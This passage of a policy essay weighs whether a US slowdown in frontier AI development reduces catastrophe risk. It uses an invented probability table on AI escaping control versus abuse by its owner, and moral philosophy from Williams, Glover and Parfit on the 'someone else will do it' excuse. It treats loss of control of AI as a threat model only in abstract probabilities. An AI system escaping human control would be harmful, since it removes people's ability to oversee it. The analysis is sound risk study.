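More recent work also complicates the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a study by Fudenberg and Koh of two companies deciding how fast to advance, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise accounts for the delay before rivals see a company's new capabilities. The results probably differ from the earlier finding because rivals in these games can respond to one another over time. A team with information about its rivals may be tempted to cut corners in a single contest, but in a longer one each side can also use that information to check that the other is still holding back.

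Both sides could also misjudge the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a chance of more than 10% of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. It adds that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. With several independent developers, the most optimistic one may go ahead after the rest have decided to wait.

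### The same slowdown under different assumptions

All the probabilities in the next table are invented. Suppose that the US would build a dangerous system first at full speed, and that after an American slowdown China builds it first instead, a few months later. Let *L* be the chance that the system escapes control, and *A* the chance that its owner abuses it badly if it doesn't escape. If both outcomes count as equally bad,

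chance of disaster = *L* + (1 − *L*) × *A*.

The first figure in each cell is for full speed and the second is for the slowdown.

| View | Escapes control (*L*) | Owner abuses it (*A*) | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very hard to control | 80% → 64% | 10% → 30% | 82% → 75% |
| AI is fairly easy to control | 10% → 8% | 10% → 30% | 19% → 36% |
| AI is fairly easy to control, and both governments are equally likely to abuse it | 10% → 8% | 30% → 30% | 37% → 36% |
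| Haste is the main danger, and the slowdown ends the race | 40% → 20% | 10% → 30% | 46% → 44% |
| Haste is the main danger, and the slowdown makes the race closer | 40% → 50% | 10% → 30% | 46% → 65% |

People who hold the views in the top two rows agree that a Chinese owner is three times as likely to abuse the system and that the delay cuts the chance of losing control by a fifth. They disagree only about how hard AI is to control, but that is enough to make the slowdown good in one case and bad in the other. On their shared assumptions, the slowdown does more good than harm if *L* at full speed is above about 59%.

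The result also depends on the delay. If the Chinese system arrived on the day the American one would have, *L* would stay at 80% in the top row and the chance of disaster would rise from 82% to 86%. Even someone very worried about losing control would then prefer that the US build it, unless they thought control was impossible.

### George and the keener rival

A country might also think it wrong to build a dangerous system even if someone else will. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reproduces parts of an essay in which Williams, a British philosopher, describes a similar choice. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival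 who would pursue the research more enthusiastically.

Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever has the best overall consequences. On that view George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right, let alone obvious. He thinks each person is specially responsible for his own actions. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that Williams objected to holding people responsible for what others do. If George refuses, the rival is responsible for the rival's research.

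George's argument for accepting the job is stronger than "someone else will do it anyway", because he would do less damage than his replacement. A company that builds AI because it expects to be more careful than its rivals reasons the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "Saviour's Trap" for a problem that can arise when developers' systems differ in how likely they are to be misaligned. If each of two developers thinks its own system would be safer, each has a reason to race, and at least one is wrong.

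Williams also considered whether George's refusal might set an example, and thought it would not, because few people would hear about it and other chemists had probably made up their minds already. But if the United States announced that it would stop building frontier AI, every government would hear about it, and other countries' plans are less settled than those chemists' opinions.

### Glover on making no difference

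The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 essay translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He points out that people could use it to defend British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid, or even taking a job in a concentration camp, since someone else would always be willing to take it. But he thinks that people who judge acts only by their consequences can't reject the argument just because they dislike its conclusions. They have to show that the act does make a difference.

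Refusing to take part can often make a difference even if someone else will do the work. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for useful work instead, which the other candidates may have no interest in doing. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A country that slowed down could similarly use its chips for safety research and ask others to stop without being accused of still racing itself.

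Glover also describes "spirals", in which people respond to how many others are doing something. When some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop too. AI development could spiral in either direction, because a general slowdown looks less realistic with each developer that continues and a little more realistic with each one that stops.

Some acts make a difference too small for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice losing one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm.

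The same reasoning applies to a developer that speeds up the AI race only slightly, but it applies less easily to the threshold date, which a single developer sets. Glover makes this distinction with elections, where an extra vote changes nothing unless the result is extremely close.

People often answer the excuse that someone else will do it anyway by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this question can lead to bad decisions. A country with armed rivals might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, but if it disarmed alone, its enemies might destroy it. He also criticizes people who refuse to take part in something wrong only to keep their hands clean, because others may suffer as a result. This is a particular problem for a government, since many of those others would be its own citizens.

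But it is risky to accept the excuse that someone else would build the system anyway, even in principle. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) notes the worry that people would use bad versions of this excuse to justify terrible acts. Governments and companies that profit from AI have a reason to overestimate how quickly others would replace them.

### Acts that matter together

Parfit (1984) describes a case in *Reasons and Persons* where being replaceable does remove the reason to act. Rising water has trapped 100 miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people by yourself somewhere else. Parfit concludes that you should save the ten. If you join the miners' rescue instead, you can claim a share of 100 saved lives, but the miners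 would have survived without you, and the ten die.

So the argument works when the replacement is certain and just as good. If China would build the same AI on the same date, with the same safeguards and under an equally trustworthy government, an American decision to stop would not prevent any harm. But an American decision to build it would not produce any extra benefit either. Like the fifth rescuer's readiness to help, China's readiness to build the AI would free the US to do something that nobody else would do, such as safety research.

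The argument is weaker if the replacement is likely but not certain. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances of very large harms. Suppose an American system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the US stops, there is a 95% chance that China builds an equally dangerous system and a 5% chance that nobody does. Stopping then lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, which could matter a great deal if the catastrophe would kill billions of people. But if the Chinese system were even slightly more dangerous, with a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping would raise the overall risk to 20.9%.

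Parfit also shows that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each could say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him, and he would have lived if neither had fired. If the US and China were each determined to build a deadly system whatever the other did, they would be in the same position.

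The countries' position is different in a stag hunt, where each is building only because it expects the other to. Each would then be wrong to think the other will build the system anyway, and by acting on that belief, each would keep the other building.

Parfit describes a related problem in which two people each make the best choice given what the other is doing, but end up with a worse result than they could have reached together. He thinks each person may still have failed to do what they should. Each should also have asked whether the two of them could do better, and should have persuaded the other to change course with them if they could. By this standard, even if racing is the best response to a rival that is racing, the US and China would each be at fault if they could have persuaded the other to stop and did not try.
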